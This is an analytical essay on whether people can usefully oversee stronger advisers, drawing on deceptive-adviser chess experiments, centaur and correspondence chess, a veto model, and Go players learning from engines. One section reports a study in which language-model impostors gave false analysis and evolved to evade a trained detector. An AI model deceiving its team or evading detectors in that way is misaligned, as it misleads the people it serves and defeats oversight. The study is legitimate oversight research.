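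Other suggestions were meant to collect more data. One was to play several games of 20 or 30 minutes instead of one long one. Another was to ask about single moves on which strong players agree and weak players don't. This would be quicker and would stop the player from judging advisers by how their earlier advice had turned out. Chris Land described a variant in which advisers discuss one position and the organiser then reveals the best move.

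Zane later said that he had never got beyond organising two games. They produced one win and one loss, with different players, advisers and opponents, and neither player had first played the engine alone for comparison. Even if the conditions had been identical, one win in two games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The games therefore can't be used to estimate how often advice goes wrong, though they are useful for seeing how it does.

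### Questioning the advisers

Willis (2023) ran a shorter test on the forum in *AI debate*. He wrote arguments about a chess position for two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive, and asked readers which move they would play. In the first position, the AIs replied to each other's arguments. At least three readers chose the deceptive AI's move, including one rated 2100, well above the level Willis had in mind. This isn't strong evidence of deception, because both moves left the player better off and the honest AI's move was only slightly stronger.

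The readers' reasons are more informative. A player rated about 1450 trusted the honest AI at first, but switched to the liar because the honest AI's analysis left out a good reply and he couldn't follow its longest line. An engine later confirmed that he was right about the missing reply. A player rated about 1400 used much the same test, distrusting any AI that ignored an obvious response, and picked the honest one in both positions. As with the Delft players who tried to spot an engine, the same kind of clue led different people to opposite conclusions.

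In the second position, readers could question the AIs, which did not respond to each other. The player rated about 1450 questioned them thoroughly, asking about several lines and bluffing that he would ignore both recommendations and play one of two moves of his own. He ended up 75% confident in one AI and followed its advice, but that AI was the liar. The move turned a good position into a bad one, from about +2 pawns to −2, while either of his own moves would have kept the game level.

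Given his confidence, he was right to take the gamble. If the honest move is worth +2 and the liar's −2, following an adviser is better on average than a level position if the adviser is more than 50% likely to be honest. His mistake was to put that chance at 75%, which he said afterwards was far too confident. The liar had dismissed Black's strongest reply in its opening statement, and he never asked the other AI about that reply. When he followed the line with an engine for six moves by each side, he still couldn't see why Black was winning.

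Willis pointed out that asking the honest AI about its rival's move would have exposed the disagreement. In a proper debate, the honest AI would have attacked that move without being asked. Here, the weakest participant had to find the flaw himself. Even if someone had shown him the right reply, he would have reached a position he couldn't evaluate.

### Teams of language models with an impostor

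Language models can play far more of these games than volunteers can. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, had teams of four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play chess against Stockfish set to a rating of 2200. On each turn, a full-strength Stockfish supplied four moves of different quality, but the team did not know which was which. Each copy analysed one move, read the other copies' analyses and recommended a move, and then the team voted.

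In some games, one member was an impostor that gave a false analysis and argued for a weak move. The researchers evolved the impostors' strategies over many rounds to do more damage and escape detection. In some conditions, they warned the team that there might be an impostor. They also trained a much smaller language model as a detector, which read the discussion and estimated the probability that each member was lying. The table gives the median evaluation of the final position, in centipawns from the team's side, over 20 games per condition.

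| Protection | No impostor | Strongest impostor |
|---|---|---|
| None | +198 | −284.5 |
| Warning | +46.5 | +145 |
| Detector's estimates shown before the vote | +93 | +30.5 |
| Warning and estimates | +33 | +31.5 |
| Detector removes suspects from the team | Not reported | +262 |

One copy of Gemini playing alone finished level, at 0. Replacing a team member with an honest but poor player reduced the result from +198 to +91, so most of the impostor's damage came from deception.

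The warning left the team about 150 centipawns worse off when everyone was honest, because members began to accuse each other and sometimes themselves. But it left the team about 430 better off when there was an impostor. If the medians are treated as averages, a warning helps on balance when the chance of an impostor is above roughly one in four. Le Mercier and colleagues advise against warnings, which makes sense if a good detector is available. Without one, a team that expects to be attacked would do better with the warning.

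When a team faced an impostor, showing it the detector's estimates helped if the team hadn't been warned but hurt if it had. In games without an impostor, the estimates were nearly always zero for everyone, yet seeing them made members more likely to abandon correct answers. A member that had correctly backed the best move against the majority gave it up 31% of the time without the estimates and 85% of the time with them. In its written reasoning, the model often treated a teammate's honesty as evidence that the teammate was right.

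Letting the detector act on its own estimates worked much better. It flagged the strongest impostors on only about a third of their turns, but one flag was enough to exclude a member for the rest of the game. It removed the impostor in 89% of the games, after seven decisions on average, and removed an honest member only once. The comparison somewhat favors the detector, because the same member was the impostor throughout each of these games. In the other conditions, the role moved at random from turn to turn, so permanent removal couldn't have worked.

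The impostor was a copy of the same model as its teammates, so these games don't test what happens when the liar is the better player. However, the detector was far smaller than Gemini and still caught the impostor. When the researchers asked Gemini to judge complete discussions without any training examples, it missed 61% of the impostors.

The detector had thousands of past discussions in which someone had labelled the liar. A person dealing with a new and much stronger adviser has no such collection, and an old collection may not help for long. A simple detector based on pairs of words scored 0.99 on the early impostors, on a scale where 1 means catching every liar and accusing nobody else, but only 0.02 after the impostors had evolved to evade it. The main detector did better, and a quick update on 20 labelled examples of a new strategy improved it for 43 of the 62 strategies tested,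 but someone first had to identify the liars in those examples.

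## Centaur chess: people with the final say over a stronger engine

A centaur is a human and an engine playing as one team, with the human choosing the moves. If having the final say over a stronger player is ever useful, it should be useful here. The engine's advice isn't deceptive, unlike that of some advisers in the deception experiments, and the human can test any idea on the engine before moving.

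Kasparov introduced the format, which he called advanced chess, in 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. He played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov said the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are weak evidence, but it makes sense that two players become more evenly matched when both get the same help with the skill that separates them.

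A match between two centaurs can't show whether either is better than its engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate two kinds of benefit that people often confuse. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone. Synergy means that it does better than either member alone:

$$P(H+A) > \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

where *P* is performance, *H* the human and *A* the engine. Any club player with Stockfish will beat herself without it, so augmentation is easy to show in chess. An overseer's final say is worth having only if there is synergy. A meta-analysis that Ciancarini and Pareschi cite, covering human–AI experiments in many fields, found augmentation on average but no average synergy.

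### The freestyle tournaments and Kasparov's claim

Freestyle chess allowed entrants to use any number of people and engines, or to let an engine play alone. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large online tournaments, usually called the PAL/CSS events. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur team consistently finished first, although engines were already superhuman.

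Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first event in 2005 with three computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for Kasparov's claim that a better process wins. If many of the entrants were amateurs with good computers, an amateur winner would not be very surprising even if all the teams were equally good. People also remember this tournament because of who won it, so it may not be typical. More importantly, nobody measured the quality of any team's process. Kasparov inferred that the amateurs' process was better from the fact that they won, so their win can't also be evidence that a better process wins.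 Testing the claim would require teaching the same method to strong and weak players and comparing their results with those of players left to their own methods.

The part of the claim about weak humans has better support. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe a study by Krakowski and colleagues that found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary tournaments and the same people's results as centaurs. This suggests chess strength mattered little once everyone had an engine. It doesn't establish what mattered instead, though Krakowski and colleagues speculated that it was technical skill, such as configuring the engine.

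Repeated success by the same people is also more convincing than one upset. Anson Williams won the seventh PAL/CSS event in 2007. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that he led the winning team in a 30-player tournament seven years later. Luck probably doesn't explain both wins. But a good collection of openings and fast computers would also help at both events, so his record doesn't show that his choices during the games were better than the engine's.

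### Regan's comparison with engines playing alone

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, compared the moves themselves. He collected 850 performances of at least 100 moves each from all eight PAL/CSS events, and 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships and half from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against each other. Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, analysed every move to a depth of 19 half-moves.

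Regan measured quality by the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice, the average loss in evaluation per move, and the same average with losses scaled down in lopsided positions, where both humans and engines lose more per move. He left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

The freestyle teams had 8 of the 10 best performances on move-matching, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100. The two groups were the same size, so if they had played equally well, each would have had about half. But the teams had slightly less than half of the best performances on both measures of error, because CEGT's engines did much better on error than the engines in the championships.

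The measures disagree, which affects how much credit the humans deserve. A team that runs several engines and plays the move most of them prefer will often match another engine's first choice, whether or not that move is better than the alternatives. The centaurs' large lead in move-matching could therefore partly reflect agreement among engines. The error measures are less prone to this problem, and they show no clear advantage for the centaurs. On the other hand, the centaurs nearly kept up with engines that had more time. The CEGT matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

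Regan's earlier study used the engine Rybka 3, and he cautioned that it may have favoured moves that older versions of Rybka would also choose, since many freestyle teams had played with those versions. Using Stockfish 4 largely removed that problem, because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed in those years. He also admits that his analyser rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did. He compares the analysis to a net that lets most particles through but can still measure how many are in the water. This defence is reasonable for comparing large groups, but weaker for the very best moves, where a centaur might have seen something that a 20-second search missed.

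Counts of the top 100 also cover only the best performances, so they don't show whether the average freestyle team played better than the average engine. That comparison would be more useful to someone deciding whether to keep a human in charge.

### What the humans did

Much of the work came before the game. The 2014 winners had a specialist in openings and databases, Nelson Hernandez. Optum, a company that profiled the team, quotes him as saying that merging millions of computer games with high-quality human games produced something better than any commercial product. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) describes the runner-up, Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, competing alone against groups with clusters of computers. He finished only a point behind the winners, so a large team was evidently not essential.

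During the game, a centaur player can run several engines and look hardest at positions where they disagree. She can also make an engine examine moves it has neglected. Engines prune heavily, so a good move that appears to lose a piece may never get a deep search. She can enter that move by hand, play a few replies and let the engine search from there. If the evaluation rises, she steps back towards the current position and checks whether the opponent could have avoided the line. She only has to choose a few lines that deserve more search, which doesn't require her to be a stronger player than the engine.

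Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines under the rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which he reached a position where a well-known opening book recommended castling. Engines of the time rated castling highly because it won a pawn, but the resulting endgame was a dead draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and won a different endgame.

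The other example is Edwards's 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, he played a bishop move that appears, at low search depth, to lose a piece. It becomes clear only several moves later that White can sacrifice a bishop and win. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month later, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position over the board and chose another move.

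He picked these games because they went well, so they can't show how often his ideas beat the engine's. When he later ran his old games through newer engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. But the games he picked still show how a person could correct a much stronger player, at least while the engines' searches did not reach the important positions.

Some of the human contribution to results was simply care, which has little to do with judging moves. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, recalls that about 95% of the chess in the 2014 tournament was of the highest quality, but that the rest had a large effect on the results. His examples include players who missed games or left the engine to play alone. A team could therefore finish high partly by avoiding serious clerical errors and beating careless opponents.

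### Correspondence chess and the rise in draws

Correspondence chess shows what happened to this contribution as engines improved. The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the result of the 33rd, and the 2026 report of the same name (Tani, 2026) covers the final now in progress.

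| Final | Years | Games | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 105 | 69% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 93% |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | 54% finished by August 2026 | 100% so far |

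Even the small share of games with a winner overstates how often anyone outplayed an opponent. In the 32nd final, 17 games had a winner, but one player lost 13 of them. A user in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of those losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were level, so the player had probably stopped playing for some other reason. Edwards took the title with two wins, and he says that one of them came from an opponent's clerical error.

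The 33rd final had ten wins, all because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players who had not finished their games against him each received a win. Every other game was drawn, including his games against the other six players, so those ten wins alone decided who shared the world title.

The pattern is similar outside the championship. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) described a draw rate of 80–90% as a crisis. In *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) put the rate at around 98% in many tournaments.

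### Does the human still add anything?

Leading players have become less confident that people add something to the engine's play. In 2016 Tim, a contributor to an academic mailing list, cited an interview with the 28th champion, Leonardo Ljubičić, as evidence that they still did at correspondence time limits. In 2023 Edwards wrote that engines with neural networks had changed everything. He thought the main hope left for humans might be to exploit small advantages through long manoeuvres, in positions where the pawns are fixed and the gain is further ahead than the engine can search.

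Edwards tried this in his game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He planned to provoke Black into advancing one pawn all the way down the board, after which he believed his attack would win. It took 37 moves to get the pawn to Black's fourth rank, and he estimated that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A player can claim a draw after 50 such moves, so he had to change his plan. He may well have understood something that his engine did not, but the game was drawn on move 119.

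Sceptics in online discussions argue that the operator now contributes so little that more computing power would easily replace her. They say that if a strong player adds a few rating points to an ordinary computer, a larger machine could add more, without copying errors. Some go too far and claim that a sequence of moves must be inferior if no superhuman engine would consider it. Superhuman engines still make mistakes, as Stockfish did when it misjudged a fortress against Leela. But a person won't necessarily find more mistakes than she introduces.

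Defenders of the human role reply that a high draw rate proves little, because both sides have a human. If two centaurs both play well enough to draw, the result doesn't show their skill. This is fair, but it also weakens the case for computing power. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski 2023), one poster reported that Tansel Turgut was using a machine that could run 256 processes at once. Turgut still drew every game except the one against Dronov. Once an ordinary computer is enough to hold a draw, a better operator or a more powerful machine can't improve the result much.

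In the same thread, Uri Blass expected the players to check every move with Stockfish but not always play its first choice. Several moves often lead to the same draw, so a player could choose many of her own moves and feel that she was directing the game. In a sense she would be, but her choices would have no measurable effect on the result.

### A match that would decide it

A useful test would match a leading correspondence player using an engine against the same engine alone, with a novice entering its moves unchanged. Both sides would have equal hardware and thinking time. In a second match, the unaided engine would get, say, ten times as much computing power. If the centaur won the first match but not the second, the human would be adding something that more hardware could replace. If the centaur won both, the sceptics would be wrong, at least for that increase in computing power.

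These matches would take a very long time if played from the normal starting position. Suppose 2% of games have a winner. Six wins for one side and none for the other would be fairly convincing, since two equal sides would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. But getting six decisive games would take around 300 games, even if the centaur never lost.

Games should give more information when the opening gives one side an advantage. In September 2025, the Welsh Correspondence Chess Federation began a trial of such openings on ICCF's server, with two groups of seven players rated over 2500. It is working with the Top Chess Engine Championship, which uses openings like these to test engines. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* lists 42 games for one group, enough for each pair of players to meet twice. The grandmaster Harvey Williamson, who is playing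 in the trial, says in another forum thread that he expects almost no draws (Uski, 2025, *ICCF tries to value draws*).

Decisive games alone won't show which player is stronger. If an opening is too lopsided, whoever has the better side wins, so two players who swap sides finish level. The best openings for comparing players are close to the boundary between a draw and a win. The trial also has no engine playing alone, so it can show which centaurs are better but not whether any is better than Stockfish.

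Nickel is running a different experiment, using a scoring system by the physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a level draw 2–2, and a draw in which one side ends with more material 3–1. This makes nearly every game informative. However, ordinary engines don't aim for extra material in a drawn position, so a human who knows the scoring could do better than her engine alone by telling it what to aim for. Her knowledge of the scoring would be a real contribution, but the result wouldn't show that she judges chess moves better than the engine.

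### A manager that can't play

Shoresh and Loewenstein isolated the task of choosing between two advisers by replacing the human with software. Their team combines a version of Leela that learned only from self-play with Maia, the engine that imitates people, set to a rating of 1900. Neither engine searches ahead. When they recommend the same move, the team plays it. When they differ, a third program, the manager, decides, but it can only choose between their two moves.

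In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Each team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish, playing each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black. The last column gives the scores converted to rating points with the Elo formula.

| Who chooses the moves | Score per game | Gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | −35 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 | 0 |
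| Stockfish 14 as manager, shallowest search | 0.478 | +55 |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, best result at any depth | 0.501 | +72 |
| Manager trained on game results | 0.544 | +101 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing the two styles didn't help by itself. Every manager that didn't choose at random did better than either engine alone, which meets the definition of synergy.

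Surprisingly, a much stronger manager was hardly any better. At its deepest setting, Stockfish would have scored 0.942 against this opponent playing its own moves, but as a manager it raised the team's score only to about 0.5. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because Stockfish judges each move as if it were going to play the rest of the game itself. It may pick a sharp move that wins with perfect follow-up, which Maia or Leela then has to find.

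The trained manager saw only the position, not the two recommended moves. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers played the game out twice, once from each recommendation, and recorded the results. From many such pairs, the manager learned which partner was more likely to have recommended the better move in a given position.

The network learned some chess, although nobody had shown it how the pieces move. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces. The researchers found no sign that it was predicting its partners' moves. Familiar ideas such as pawn structure and freedom for the king explained little about its choices. A person doing the same job would probably have trouble turning what it learned into rules.

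The benefit shrank as the partners became unequal. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired the same version of Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against correspondingly stronger opponents. Both managers still improved on Leela alone when they used the weakest of the three, but neither did with the other two. The more unequal pairings are closer to an overseer's position, since a superhuman engine is far stronger than the person supervising it.

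The oracle did much better even in the most unequal teams. It tried both moves against the actual opponent, played out the rest of the game each time and kept the move with the better result. Nobody can do that in a real game, but the result shows that the weaker partner's suggestions were still valuable. The oracle took them only occasionally, so most of their value came from a small number of decisions, which are hard to recognise in advance and rare in the training data.

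Two features make the model more favourable than real oversight. The manager learned from thousands of completed games between the same partners and the same opponent, while a person with a new engine has little record to learn from. The model also involved no real humans. On the other hand, a human centaur can ask for more analysis, as Edwards did, as well as choose between two moves.

### When a veto helps

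An overseer with the final say faces the same choice as the manager, except that one of the recommendations is her own. Call the engine wrong in a position if the move that she would play instead is better. Let *e* be the share of positions where the engine is wrong. She overrules it with probability *h* when it is wrong and *f* when it is right. If a justified veto gains *G* on average and a mistaken one costs *L*, her vetoes improve the result only if

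$$e\,h\,G > (1-e)\,f\,L$$

When the gains and losses are equal, this means that her vetoes of wrong moves must outnumber her vetoes of right ones. It isn't enough for *h* to be higher than *f*, because a strong engine is right far more often than it is wrong, so she has many more chances to veto a right move.

In an invented example, an engine is wrong in 2% of positions. The overseer overrules it in half of those, but also in 5% of the positions where it is right. In 1,000 positions, she corrects 10 of its 20 errors and replaces 49 of its 980 good moves with worse ones. She does net harm even though she is ten times as likely to overrule the engine when it is wrong. To break even, she would have to overrule only about 1% of its good moves.

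If a new version is wrong in only 0.2% of positions and she still catches half of the errors, she makes one useful correction in 1,000 positions, and a single mistaken veto would cancel it out. Her judgement is no worse, but the standard it has to meet is about ten times stricter. The same change would explain how human help could be valuable in 2005 and nearly worthless 20 years later.

Whether vetoes help overall also depends on how much each one gains or loses. In many chess positions the second-best move is almost as good as the best, so a mistaken veto may lose very little. If each of the 10 corrections in the first example gained half a point and each of the 49 mistakes lost a twentieth of a point, the overseer would gain 5 points and lose 2.45. An overseer who uses her veto only where the alternative looks safe can therefore be wrong fairly often and still gain overall.

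She can also check a veto before using it, by running a deeper search on her own move and dropping the idea if the engine still rejects it. If this stops 90% of her mistaken vetoes and 40% of her justified ones, she is left with 6 corrections and about 5 mistakes, so her vetoes help overall even if each mistake loses as much as a correction gains. Edwards's method of confirming human ideas by computer is similar. The check works less well when the engine has a blind spot, as superhuman Go programs do, because a deeper search may repeat the original error and lead her to drop a correct veto.

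## How players changed after learning from superhuman programs

An overseer whose vetoes do more harm than good might improve with training. Professional Go players have trained with superhuman engines since 2017, when such programs first became available to download. They can use an engine to evaluate any move in a game they have just finished, but tournament rules forbid using one during play, so any improvement in their tournament moves must reflect an improvement in the players themselves.

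### Seventy-one years of professional moves

In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, the engine KataGo chose its own move and estimated the win probability *W* after that move and after the one the professional had played. The score for the professional's move is

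$$100 - (W_{\text{engine}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

with both probabilities in per cent. If KataGo gives its own choice 55% and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97.

Yearly averages could rise just because better players replaced weaker ones, so Shin and colleagues estimated the effect of each year after adjusting for each player's own level. That estimate barely changed from 1950 to 2016. They had expected more progress, since professionals spent those decades studying openings full time. The estimate rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available to the public.

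They also found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. As the database grows, this novel move should come later, because players have already tried more of the early sequences. For decades it did, but after 2016 novel moves suddenly began to come earlier.

Novel moves also got better. Before the programs arrived, a game's novel move scored 0.61 points lower than its other moves on average. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the difference to 0.09.

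These figures don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that novelty produced the improvement. By this definition, a game has only one novel move out of as many as 60, so that move's extra gain of about half a point adds less than 0.01 of a point to the average move, compared with a total rise of about 0.6. Leaving the known sequences early might also lead to positions that players handle better, but the comparison doesn't measure that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better moves or only accompanied them.

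### Did the engines cause the improvement?

A before-and-after comparison can't show the cause by itself, because anything else that changed in 2016 and 2017 could have produced the same pattern. For example, professionals may have studied harder once Go drew worldwide attention. The long plateau makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show which of the changes in those two years mattered.

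The scoring could also create part of the rise. KataGo works much like the programs players were studying. If it rates one of two equally good moves slightly higher, a player who learns to favor that move will score higher without winning any more games.

The best evidence about the cause comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used the engine Leela Zero to score 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, and some players had no access to the new programs while serving. After Leela Zero came out, only players with access improved.

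Comparing players in military service with their civilian colleagues is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but a soldier also loses his coaches, his sparring partners and most of his study time, so he might have fallen behind in 2012 as well. Making the same comparison for earlier recruits would show how much of the difference is due to military service itself.

In the Korean data, players' moves improved only slightly between the AlphaGo match in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, and much more afterwards. The match had shown players only AlphaGo's moves, while Leela Zero let them see a win probability for each candidate move and the continuation it predicted. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an engine's reasoning, not from its moves alone, though the "reasoning" here was only a list of numbers and variations. Players could also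 use Leela Zero to analyse any position, whereas they had only a limited set of AlphaGo's games, so the amount of feedback may have mattered as much as the kind.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), later accepted by the Strategic Management Journal, Choi, Kang and colleagues date the start of the change to February 2017, when an update to Leela, a predecessor of Leela Zero, made it the first public Go program to surpass the best humans. They scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before the update, the average move lowered the player's win probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller. The number of serious errors, meaning drops of at least ten points, fell by about a third.

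The improvement was only about 0.22 points in the first quarter after the release, and it grew by roughly 0.12 points every quarter. This gradual growth looks more like people learning than the effect of a sudden change in tournament rules.

Any professional could download the program, so Choi and colleagues had no clean control group and instead compared groups that probably used it to different extents. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had followed the same trend before the release. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where professionals adopted the programs more slowly. These comparisons probably understate the effect, since the older and Japanese players were learning from engines too.

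Professionals' moves did not improve after a new version of the program Crazy Stone came out in 2015, when it was still far weaker than they were. So extra practice against a machine wasn't enough to improve their play.

Bias in an engine's scoring does not affect game results. The younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. But young players normally gain on older ones over time, even without engines. With controls for rank and other factors, the increase in their win rate was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of it. The engines very likely caused most of the improvement in opening moves, but it is less clear how many more games players won because of it.

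### Openings and the rest of the game

Weaker and stronger professionals improved by similar proportions. In Choi and colleagues' data, players in the lowest ranks cut their losses per move by up to 49% and players in the top tenth by up to 45%. Improvement varied much more with the stage of the game than with the player's strength.

| Study | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2021 | Each player's own moves 1–50 | Clear improvement |
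| Shin and colleagues, 2021 | Each player's own moves 51–140 | No visible improvement |
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | Moves 1–30 of the game | Younger players gained 0.203 points more than older ones |
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | Moves 1–180 of the game | Younger players gained 0.050 points more |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | Moves 1–50 of the game | Improvement both before and after move 20 |

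The counts differ, because a player's fiftieth move is about the hundredth move of the game. With that allowance, the studies agree fairly well. The figure for moves 1 to 180 includes the first 30, so it hides how small the later effect was. If 30 moves average 0.203 and all 180 average 0.050, the remaining 150 average

$$\frac{180 \times 0.050 - 30 \times 0.203}{150} \approx 0.02$$

This is about a tenth of the opening figure. The calculation is rough because some games end before move 180, and it covers the younger players' additional gain rather than the total gain for all players.

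In the Korean data, the difference between the players' moves and the engine's was largest around each player's moves 31 to 60, so players still had plenty to learn at the point in the game where their gains ended. This counts against Choi and colleagues' suggestion that players had most to learn in the opening because a nearly empty board is the hardest to evaluate.

Repetition seems a better explanation. A professional meets the same opening positions hundreds of times and can check each one with an engine, but a given middlegame position will probably never occur again. To benefit from the engine in middlegames, she has to draw a general lesson from one position and apply it to another. Shin, Kim and Kim similarly suggest that middlegames are too complex and too different from one another for players to learn much from earlier ones.

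### Do players understand the moves or memorise them?

In the larger 2023 study, Shin and colleagues checked in several ways whether players had just memorised the engine's moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Replies also improved in positions where the opponent had just departed from the engine's line, which a memorised sequence would not cover. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before the change, players' moves were still novel unusually early in the game, so players had not simply copied their new sequences from those engine games.

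The improvement after move 20 is the researchers' other main evidence. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so a player can't have memorised the best move for that whole-board position.

She may still have memorised part of it. Go openings consist largely of standard exchanges in the four corners, and a player can use a sequence she knows by heart in one corner while the other three look unfamiliar. Eight moves in each corner make 32, so the whole board can be new at move 25 even though every exchange on it is familiar. Players also study the common departures, so the test of replies to an opponent's departures has the same problem.

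Moves that differ from the engine's first choice don't prove understanding either. A player might remember the engine's second choice, or remember that a traditional move is bad and avoid it. These checks rule out players simply reciting whole sequences, but players could still be relying heavily on memory.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train daily with programs such as KataGo and tend to copy their moves. It also reports that the top-ranked Shin Jinseo matches the engine's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure means little by itself, because the match rate depends heavily on the engine and the stage of the game, and professionals since 1950 matched KataGo about 40% of the time in the first 60 moves.

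In interviews quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jinseo said that he trains by reviewing the engine's suggested moves and their win probabilities, and treats a fall from 60% to 40% as an error. He also said that the old practice of replaying a game with colleagues to look for mistakes had become almost meaningless. The engine identifies mistakes far more reliably than colleagues could, but it doesn't offer reasons as they could. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a forum post by Graham with excerpts from an MIT Technology Review article, quotes the Go professor Nam Chi-hyung as saying that top players have not yet deduced the general principles behind the engines' moves.

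Players also copied authorities long before engines existed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes one opening in which a certain reply on the eighth move had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called the reply poor, and it vanished from professional play.

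### Corner patterns and first moves

If players were copying the same programs, their openings should have become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues tested this on the first eight alternating moves in a corner, using more than 52,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total before 2017, and their share then rose to as much as 37%. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before but soon accounted for 18.7% of all corner patterns.

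Another measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to going from about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

The convergence was strongest among the best players. In 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that engines don't explain their moves, so a player needs great skill to use them. That may be true, but top players also have the strongest reasons to prepare in detail, and a player can memorise a fashionable pattern without understanding it. Players also spent less time on these patterns during games and more on later moves, as they would if recalling the opening and saving their thinking for positions they couldn't prepare.

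Beheim found a much smaller effect over a longer period, using the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. The variety of these openings was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, and then increased moderately. The rate of change peaked in 2018 and soon returned to its earlier level. By comparison, professionals in the 1930s tried a far wider range of first moves, most of which later disappeared.

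The two results are compatible. Players can agree on where to put the first stones and still have many ways to continue in each corner, and the engines mainly changed those continuations. Beheim also points out that programs trained without human games arrived at many of the first moves people already used. The engines therefore had relatively little to correct in those moves.

His historical data suggest that how professionals were grouped also influenced variety. Openings were most varied when professionals formed many small communities, and variety fell as these merged into a few large ones. The internet was therefore probably making players more alike, at least in their first moves, before they had superhuman engines. But the four leading corner patterns had kept a stable share for well over a decade before 2017, so the engines are the more likely cause of the sudden convergence in corner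 play.

### More complicated games, and the errors in them

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the opening in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They developed a measure of "tension", meaning how far the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. Tension is high when a single move can affect several groups at once. To calculate it, the researchers use KataGo to estimate who will own each point at the end of the game. They then add a stone at a random empty point and record how the estimates shift for each group of stones and each contested area. After repeating this with several random stones, they link the groups and areas whose estimates move together or in opposite directions, with stronger links between nearby ones. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix of links.

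They applied this measure to about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026. Total tension over the first 200 moves was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Modern professional games come close to those of strong engines on this measure.

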